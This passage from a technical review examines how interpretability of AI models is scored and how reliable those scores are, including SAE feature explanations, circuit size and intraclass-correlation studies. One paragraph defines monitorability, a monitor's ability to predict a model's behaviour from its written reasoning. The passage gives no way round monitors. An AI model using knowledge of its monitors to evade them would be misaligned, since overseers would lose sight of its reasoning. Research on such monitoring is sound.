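| Nearest neighbours (compares each case with known ones) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Large language models | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Language model with a nearest-neighbour monitor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |

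Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, so the third and fourth rows largely describe the same models. Their scores differ because Novack rated different kinds of explanation. For transformers, these were technical analyses of the network's internal workings, and for language models, they were the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers. Each rating therefore applies to a model together with a way of explaining it. The language model scores higher overall despite its lower faithfulness because its written reasoning is easy to read and obtain. Novack advises teams to balance the criteria according to how the model will be used, and says a healthcare model should do especially well on faithfulness and consistency.

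The scorecard defines only the ends of its scale, so two raters could reasonably disagree about whether to give a model a 3 or a 4. The published scores are for whole classes of system, so a hospital choosing between two language models would find the same 3.0 for both and would have to rate each one itself.

Researchers can also test written reasoning instead of rating it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour, for instance from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* calculates it by multiplying the true positive rate, which is the share of cases with the property that the monitor identifies, by the true negative rate, which is the share of cases without the property that the monitor clears. A monitor that identifies 80 percent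 of the cases with the property and clears 90 percent of those without it scores 0.72. The measure does not require the reasoning to be a complete record of what the model computed.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored image-recognition networks by comparing their units with labelled pictures. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. Each unit produces a map of where in an image it is active. The researchers set a threshold for each unit that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of locations across the whole dataset, and marked the regions above it. They then compared those regions, M, with the pixels that carry a given label, L:

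IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union is the area that a unit's regions and a concept both cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the overlap is 200, the ratio is 200 / 2,300, or about 0.09. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

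The threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the lamps each covered 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough, so 92 percent of the unit's regions could lie outside any lamp. Still, lamps take up a tiny part of the dataset, and a unit that had nothing to do with them would overlap them much less than this. The overlap doesn't measure whether people find the matched units easier to understand, which other researchers have tested with human participants.

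Network Dissection measures interpretability by how well single units match concepts that people have already named. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, but its units matched far fewer concepts. A low score can therefore mean that the network spreads a concept over many units, which SAEs were later designed to handle.

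A layer's score is the number of different labels its units match. A second lamp detector therefore adds nothing, and neither does a unit that matches no label, whether it responds to noise or to something obvious that nobody labelled. The score also ignores how much each unit contributes to the network's decisions, so a network could have detectors for 100 concepts and rely mainly on units that match no label.

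### Automated interpretability scores

Scores based on labelled images cover only concepts that somebody listed in advance. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) avoided this limit by having GPT-4 write an explanation of each unit, or neuron, in the older language model GPT-2, and then predict the neuron's activity from the explanation. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

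Researchers now mostly apply the method to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE on a large body of text (10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a short description of what they have in common.
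3. Give the description and some other excerpts to a language model, the scorer, and test how well it can predict the feature's activity.

There are three common tests for the last step. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

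r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

In detection, the scorer only has to say whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places. Both can use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

Guessing scores about 0 in simulation and 0.5 in detection and fuzzing. Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

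Suppose a feature responds to words for going back, and the explainer describes it as "returning to a place". In the excerpt "We needed to go back home", the true activations are 0, 0, 0, 4, 8 and 0. The scorer predicts activity on "back" and "home", with values of 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4. Both lists average 2, and their correlation is r = 40 / √(56 × 56) = 0.71. In practice, the scorer would simulate many excerpts. For detection, the scorer reads ten excerpts in which the feature is active and ten in which it isn't. It correctly identifies seven of the active excerpts and nine of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy is (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.80. For fuzzing, it accepts nine of ten correctly marked excerpts and rejects eight of ten wrongly marked ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Researchers usually publish the average across features. If two other features score 0.95 and 0.53 on detection,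 the average for the three is 0.76.

### Different tests under one name

Two published scores of 0.76 may measure different things. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports mean balanced accuracy on fuzzing for 400 random features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found such scores unstable under arbitrary changes to the pipeline. They instead use the area under the curve, the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random inactive one. They also describe a purity test, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are confined to the concept in its explanation.

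*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, reports plain accuracy on 14 excerpts per feature. Ten are random, two are those that activate the feature most strongly, and two come from a sample that favours strong activation. Since most features are rarely active, the ten random excerpts will usually all be inactive. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would then get 10 / 14, or 0.71, without reading the explanation. That would meet a regulator's hypothetical licensing threshold of 0.70, even though the scorer's balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

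The tests also measure different kinds of understanding. Paulo and colleagues explain one feature as marking verbs that link a subject to additional information. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the right kind of word but not the sentences in which the feature responds to it. The explanation of another feature, for web addresses that contain search terms, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognize a marked web address but could not predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

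All of these tests score an explanation of a feature, so a low score does not show that the feature has no simple explanation. The explainer may have missed it. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer examples sampled from one feature's whole range of activity, it wrote a vague description about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54 on detection. When they showed it only the examples where the feature was most active, it wrote a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. For a different feature, the most active examples led to the worse explanation.

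Nor do these tests measure what a feature does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues' method has the same limit, and OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It could be telling the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but scored only 0.6 on detection, since the texts in which it is active have no simple pattern. They propose an intervention score for such cases:

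intervention score = average of [log P(explanation | text with the feature altered) − log P(explanation | normal text)]

An intervention score is based on the probability that a scorer model gives to a feature's explanation after reading the output of the model being studied. The score is high if altering the feature changes the output in the way the explanation describes. Researchers have to use the same intervention strength when comparing features, because a strong enough intervention can force the same output every time, which is easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so an average of fuzzing scores will understate how well people can understand some features.

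### From features to the whole model

The published average usually covers a small sample of features, and researchers do not always draw that sample from the whole dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) follows the SAEBench procedure for 1,000 features per SAE and reports the average for a random 100 of them. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also averages over 100 features, using GPT-4o's rubric scores, but draws them from a pool already filtered by how strongly and how often each feature is active. Features that are almost never active are difficult to include. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15 percent were never active in their 10 million tokens, and 30 percent were active no more than 200 times.

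Tests that use random text can also score incomplete explanations of rare features too highly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the test excerpts mention neither, an explanation that lists only Socrates gets a perfect score, because the scorer correctly predicts no activity for every excerpt.

A plain average gives every feature the same weight, regardless of how much the model uses it. If the three features in the example above supply 20, 10 and 70 percent of the total activation, weighting them by those shares gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.63 instead of 0.76. Zhang and Wang checked how much this matters in more than 600 SAEs. In their test, the scorer ranks three excerpts by how active the feature is, and a random guess would be right about 17 percent of the time. The scorer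 was right 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference is small on average, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap, but in one design the top quarter scored 61.5 percent and the bottom quarter 69.9 percent. A feature with a large share of activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on what the model writes.

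A bigger omission is that the automated score covers only the features that make up the SAE's approximation x̂ and ignores the error x − x̂. An SAE with ten perfectly explained features would score 1.0 even if it reconstructed almost nothing of x, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether an SAE is thorough or covers only a few easy patterns. Zhang and Wang therefore treat completeness as a separate requirement, and SAE researchers commonly publish the reconstruction error alongside the interpretability score.

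Even a score with no error would describe only one SAE at one point in the network. Researchers typically train a separate SAE for each layer they study, and they could describe every feature accurately without knowing how features in one layer produce those in the next. The score measures how easy it is to describe when individual features are active, which is useful for understanding a model but doesn't cover how the model gets from its input to its output.

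### Circuit size

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured that process more directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect parts of the network, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each part then has few connections, which should make it easier to trace how the model does something.

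To compare models, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. One is whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a search procedure deletes as many nodes (neurons and similar small components) as it can, and freezes each deleted node at its average activation. It has to keep the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The remaining nodes form the circuit, and its size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between them. The model's score is the geometric mean over the 20 tasks:

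G = (E₁ × E₂ × … × E₂₀)^(1/20)

Smaller circuits score better. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that had similar pretraining loss, meaning both predicted text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Matching the two models on loss matters because a model can get smaller circuits by being less capable. The researchers also deleted only the circuit, and performance on the task dropped severely, which shows that the model depends on those parts.

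Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". To check that people could understand the circuits, they spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the place where the quotation ends.

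The researchers used their understanding of the circuit for nested lists to predict when the model would fail. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did fail this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, though their prediction came from manual analysis and not from the edge count.

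The edge count also depends on the search procedure. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with their procedure than with a simpler one, and still had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand. The published size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and a better search could improve a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

Combining the 20 circuit sizes with a geometric mean prevents one huge circuit from dominating the model's score, but it also makes a single failure hard to see. If one circuit becomes ten times larger and the other 19 stay the same, G rises by only 12 percent. The 20 tasks are also a tiny sample of what even a small coding model does, and the parts of a circuit may be used for other tasks too. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main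 components of the nested-list circuit have 283, and the circuit uses 4. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

### Scoring individual weights

A follow-up from July 2026 starts from the weights and needs no list of tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, as short Python functions, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not:

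recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

CE is the model's loss in predicting the text, and CE₀ is that loss for the intact model. ΔCE is how much the loss rises when the weight is set to zero everywhere. CE_f is the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, and CE_¬f is the loss with it restored everywhere else. Suppose that setting a weight to zero raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, which undoes 80% of the rise, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.8) and one minus the inverse (0.9), so it is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition,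 a rule that applied everywhere would get a perfect score of 1 despite being uninformative.

In the strictest version of the test, a rule must still work on average across ten new samples of text. By that standard, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model were interpretable, compared with 9.6 percent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models.) When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead tested rules on the same text the language model had used to write them, 12.0 percent of the weights passed in the dense model that scored 0.4 percent on new samples.

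This score counts a weight as interpretable if there is a short description of when it matters. It does not measure what the weight contributes then or how it works with other weights. The interpretable share of a model's weights also depends on which weights are included. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave out weights that are exactly zero, although they regard these as trivially interpretable because they do nothing. About 99 percent of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero. Including them would raise the interpretable share from 15 percent to more than 99 percent without changing the number of nonzero weights that nobody can describe.

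## Whether the same model would get the same score twice

Two laboratories could follow the same published procedure on the same model and still report different scores, because most procedures involve choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as which sentences to sample. If such choices change the score more than real differences between models do, the score can't be used to compare models.

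Error in automated interpretability scores can come from the corpus, the random draw of excerpts from it, the language model that writes the explanations, and the wording of each explanation. It can also come from the random seed used to train the SAE, because two SAEs with the same design and data but different seeds learn partly different features. When people judge the explanations, the choice of raters is another source of error.

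Tomsett and colleagues made an early application of psychometric reliability to interpretability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's prediction, and saliency metrics score how faithful the maps are. The paper defines inter-method reliability as the degree to which a metric's scores for different saliency methods rise and fall together across images. Internal consistency is the degree to which different metrics agree about the same maps, as they should if they all measure faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues also tried to create images for which they knew the correct map, but this worked only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses similar tests, including inter-rater reliability, which treats each image as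 a rater ranking the saliency methods.

### The intraclass correlation

Suppose a researcher scores many features, several times each, with a new random draw of excerpts every time. The intraclass correlation is:

ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

The between-feature variance measures how much features really differ, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes from draw to draw. If the first is 0.02 and the second is 0.06, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25, so three quarters of the variance in a single set of scores is due to the draw.

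Averaging several draws reduces the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k measurements, where r is the reliability of one:

R = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With nine draws, R = 9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 0.75. Dividing the within-feature variance by nine gives the same result, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0067) = 0.75. The formula assumes that errors in different draws are independent, but nine draws from one unusual corpus all share that corpus's error, and averaging does not remove it.

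### Changing the pipeline one step at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured these errors for four automated scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied one step at a time:

- four corpora (two of general web text, one of Wikipedia articles and one of computer code)
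- five random draws, each of ten excerpts from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly
- two explainers of similar ability, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini
- four wordings of each explanation, consisting of the original and three paraphrases

The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
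|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

For simulation and purity, the intraclass correlation (ICC) across random draws is close to zero, so a feature's score on one draw barely predicts its score on the next. Detection is slightly more reliable, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would require averaging 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B.

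For one Pythia-160M feature, all five draws led the explainer to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Detection gave 0.65 every time. Because the explanation hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability to the text on which the scorer tested it. Similar explanations therefore don't establish that a laboratory's scores are stable.

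Detection's low ICC may reflect small differences between features rather than poor repeatability. Within each draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only about 0.05 or 0.06. When features' scores are this close together, a score can repeat to within a few hundredths and still have a low ICC.

A feature's score may also differ between corpora because of the feature itself rather than an error. A feature that responds to computer code may be harder to explain from Wikipedia articles. For example, explanations of one feature mentioned bacteria and disease on ordinary text but computer viruses on code, and both kinds scored fairly well. However, specialization poorly explains why results differ between the two web-text corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other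 no more than expected by chance.

They also compared these sources of error with the effect of SAE architecture, which researchers usually want the scores to measure. They fitted a model that splits the variance among corpus, draw, explainer, wording and architecture. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 50 percent of this variance in simulation scores, the corpus for 38 percent and architecture for 2 percent. Architecture accounted for 3 percent or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and language model, and for 15 percent in the other, detection on Apertus-8B. (The paper's main text gives some slightly different figures.) With everything else fixed, the largest difference between two architectures was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation on Pythia-160M, but the same two were virtually tied on fuzzing.

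Given these figures, a researcher who scores two SAEs on one corpus with one draw can't attribute the difference in scores to architecture. But the figures don't show that architecture is unimportant, because the study compared only three architectures, which may be about equally interpretable, and it compared the combined variance from four pipeline choices with the variance from architecture alone. Scores may be even less stable than reported, because the study used one layer per model and a single scorer, which also wrote the paraphrases.

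Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat their evaluation with new random draws before interpreting a difference. If the ICC is below 0.50, or if the list of top features changes almost completely, researchers should not use the scores to make comparisons between papers. They describe passing the check as a minimum condition, not evidence of validity.

### Repeating the standard benchmark

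Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE had about 65,000 features and was for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Several of the evaluations train a probe, a simple classifier, on the SAE's features.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
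|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | How well explanations predict when features are active | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | How well five features identify a concept, over 113 tasks | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Whether one can change one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | How much of a probe's bias disappears when one removes the features tied to it | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
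| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether removing features for one profession harms mainly that profession's probe | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who runs each of two SAEs once. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Since five runs give only a rough estimate of s, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, from the t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96:

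smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

One run each is enough to distinguish automated interpretability scores of 0.84 and 0.81, but not 0.84 and 0.83. Two targeted probe perturbation scores must differ by at least 0.083 to be distinguishable, which is almost as large as the average score on that metric.

An evaluation can give nearly the same score on repeated runs and still fail to distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored each at 28 points during training. Reconstruction error varied 14 times as much between SAEs as from one checkpoint to the next. The automated interpretability score varied only 1.8 times as much, and Chanin compares picking the best SAE from a single checkpoint at such ratios to flipping a coin.

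Scores on targeted probe perturbation with 50 or more features declined for all four SAEs as training went on. Scores on spurious correlation removal declined for two of the four, even at its standard setting of 10 features. The other main evaluations mostly improved or stayed flat. Taken at face value, the declines would mean that training makes an SAE worse, and Chanin recommends against using either of the two evaluations that declined.

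Chanin then examined the small differences that researchers usually care about by training four variants of one architecture, each from three seeds. The variance of each metric was split into differences between variants, differences between seeds and fluctuation during training. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a large enough share of variance between variants to confidently rule out chance, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. For automated interpretability, 16 percent of the variance was between variants, 11 percent was between seeds and 72 percent was fluctuation during training.

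For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so a laboratory that trained each variant once would have announced a winner that depended largely on its seed. Chanin points out that this count is weak evidence by itself. If winners were random, a metric would have three different winners with probability (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = 0.375, which would give about 13 such metrics. Another nine metrics had the same winner every time, compared with about two expected by chance, so some of the metrics do carry a signal.

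Chanin also measured how well different metrics agree, using rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar variants. Individual correlations are crude because each compares rankings of only four SAEs, but the averages cover 30 metrics for the first group and 17 for the second. Metrics from the same family sometimes disagreed too. For example, probing with one feature and probing with ten ranked the similar variants in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

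To check whether the scores track the quality of an SAE, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 features with known directions, so that each SAE's benchmark score could be compared with how closely its dictionary matched the true features. For sparse probing, the evaluation sae-probes is derived from, the correlation between the two was 0.49 to 0.87 for concepts the SAE could be expected to represent. For targeted probe perturbation, it was about zero at the standard setting. For spurious correlation removal, it fell from 0.65 with 10 features to −0.64 with 500, and even with 10, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

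This test could not cover automated interpretability, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. Matching the true directions also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the features. Most of the audit used a single language model, Gemma-2-2b. The most reliable evaluation, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets, while the original version of that evaluation used five. To make scores more reliable, Chanin recommends that other evaluations also use more data and choose features reproducibly.

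### When people do the rating

Human ratings can serve as a check on automated scores, but a high average rating does not show that raters agree about which explanations are better. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) organized facts about a network's parts into structured records called Manifestation Units, which a chatbot used to answer questions about the network. Fifteen people, from beginners to experts, rated conversations with the chatbot on qualities such as comprehensibility, faithfulness and usefulness. Their 612 ratings averaged above 4 out of 5. Chouman and colleagues use the ratings only as a sanity check on the chatbot's answers, and report that the results were consistent across levels of expertise.

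When nearly all ratings are high, raters can seem to agree closely even though their ratings have no reliability. Suppose one rater gives four explanations 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5. Their ratings never differ by more than a point and have the same average, but the correlation between them is zero. The ratings support the claim that the explanations are generally good, but they don't help rank them. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rater were 0.10, a study would need 27 raters per explanation for the reliability of their average rating to reach 0.75, assuming independent errors. Studies that use expert panels to rate interpretability should therefore report the ICC along with the percentage of close agreements.

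### Reliability for features and reliability for models

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how reliably a test distinguishes one feature from another, and Chanin measured how reliably a benchmark distinguishes one SAE from another. A rating for AI models needs to distinguish one model from another, and its reliability can be much higher or much lower than that of the test or the benchmark.

A model's average score can be more repeatable than the scores of its single features because errors in those scores partly cancel. In the earlier example, feature scores had a between-feature variance of 0.02 and a within-feature variance of 0.06, giving an ICC of 0.25. If a tester scores 1,000 random features once each and the errors are independent, the variance of their average is 0.08 / 1,000 = 0.00008, a standard deviation of about 0.009. This fits Chanin's results on four SAEs from three language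 models, where the average automated interpretability score over 1,000 features had a standard deviation of 0.003 or 0.004 between runs.

But a stable average is informative only if models differ by more than its error. Suppose the true averages of competing models have a standard deviation of 0.05, or a variance of 0.0025. With an error variance of 0.00008, reliability is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00008) = 0.97. If the standard deviation is 0.005, reliability falls to 0.24. Scoring more features would reduce only the error that comes from sampling them.

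Some errors affect every feature at once, so averaging over more features doesn't reduce them. If the choice of SAE shifts a model's average score with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two reliabilities fall to 0.84 and 0.05.

Shared errors of this kind appear in the published data. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 across the five draws, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. The average detection score was stable, at 0.611 to 0.629. If errors were independent, an average over more than 200 features should vary by only a few hundredths, so something about each draw must have moved most features' simulation scores in the same direction. The five draws also ranked in the same order by average simulation score on Apertus-8B. This shared shift lowers the ICC, but a rough calculation from the published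 averages and standard deviations suggests that removing it would raise simulation's ICC to only about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B.

A model's score can depend on which SAE is used, as Chanin's four SAEs illustrate. Two of them were for the same layer of Gemma-2-2b and differed mainly in dictionary size. Their automated interpretability scores were 0.820 and 0.839. The SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, two very different language models, scored 0.868 and 0.860. The gap between the two SAEs for Gemma-2-2b was more than twice the gap between these two models. All four scores are repeatable, but one or two SAEs per model are too few to show how much of a difference in scores is due to the model.

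Even the ranking of the two models in van der Ben and colleagues' study changes between experiments. On detection, Pythia-160M had the higher average in all five random draws, by 0.618 to 0.601 overall. In the experiment on corpora, which used the same web text and the same explainer, Apertus-8B led by 0.694 to 0.655. The two experiments sampled features separately and chose excerpts differently. The difference in excerpts can't fully explain the reversal, because the experiment on explainers chose excerpts as the corpus experiment did, and Pythia-160M led again, by 0.643 to 0.617. Van der Ben and colleagues did not set out to compare the two models, but anyone who used just one of these experiments to do so would have reported a clear winner.

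### A study that would settle it

Psychometricians use a generalizability study to separate several sources of error at once. For an interpretability score, researchers would take perhaps 20 competing models and train several SAEs for each, with different seeds. They would then score every SAE on the same set of corpora with the same set of explainers, and estimate how much variance comes from each source. The reliability of a ranking would be:

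R = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mc)/C + V(me)/E + V(s)/S + V(r)/(C·E·S)]

V(m) is the variance between models. V(mc) and V(me) measure how much the differences between models change with the corpus and with the explainer. V(s) is the variance between SAEs for the same model, and V(r) is the remaining error, including the sampling of features. C, E and S are the numbers of corpora, explainers and SAEs used to score each model.

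Suppose the study found variances of 9 between models, 4 between corpora, 2 between explainers, 6 between SAEs and 1 for the remaining error, in units of 0.0001. A score from one corpus, one explainer and one SAE would have a reliability of 9 / 22 = 0.41. Scoring enough features to eliminate the remaining error would raise it only to 9 / 21 = 0.43. Using four corpora, two explainers and six SAEs would raise it to 0.75. A rating organization could use these results to decide whether to spend its money on more features, corpora, explainers or SAEs.

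If one corpus gives every model a higher score than another does, the ranking stays the same, but more models pass a licensing threshold. The variance from such shifts therefore has to be added to the error when the score is used for a threshold. If corpora contributed 5 to this variance and explainers 3, the reliability of the simplest score would fall from 0.41 to 9 / 30 = 0.30. A regulator could avoid these shifts by prescribing one corpus and one explainer, and V(mc) and V(me) would show how far the rating could be trusted with other corpora and explainers.

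The study would be affordable for small models. Chanin needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each of the four very different SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, so training six SAEs for each of 20 models of that size would take about 1,440 GPU-hours. It would cost far more for the largest commercial models, and outsiders would need access to the activations. The 20 models should be close competitors, because mixing tiny and huge ones would inflate V(m).

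## Whether the scores depend on what the model has learned

Scientists often check whether a measurement responds to the right thing by using a negative control, in which they remove that thing and measure again. If a virus test comes back positive on distilled water, a positive result from a patient is not evidence of infection. Similarly, if an interpretability score stays high after researchers remove what the model has learned, there is no evidence that the score depends on that learning, however repeatable it is.

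An automated interpretability score depends on a trained model, an SAE trained on its activations, and explanations of the SAE's features. Researchers have removed or corrupted each of these in turn.

### Randomizing the model

A language model starts with random weights and learns everything it knows about language from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of each. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

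They also ran the trained models on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input carried no information about the words in the text. Explanations should do no better than chance here.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 random features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were near chance. Detection scores and several standard measures of reconstruction showed a broadly similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that automated scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. The scores therefore seem to get worse at separating trained from randomized models as models grow, at least within this family.

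The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in the examples that activate it most. A feature active on only one token has entropy 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has entropy 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise.

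One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about a tennis club, running shoes or equipment for medical simulations. A feature like this is easy to explain because it responds to a word regardless of its meaning. The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, but an average fuzzing score does not give these features more weight.

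### Randomizing the dictionary

Instead of randomizing the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, limited what the SAE could learn. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

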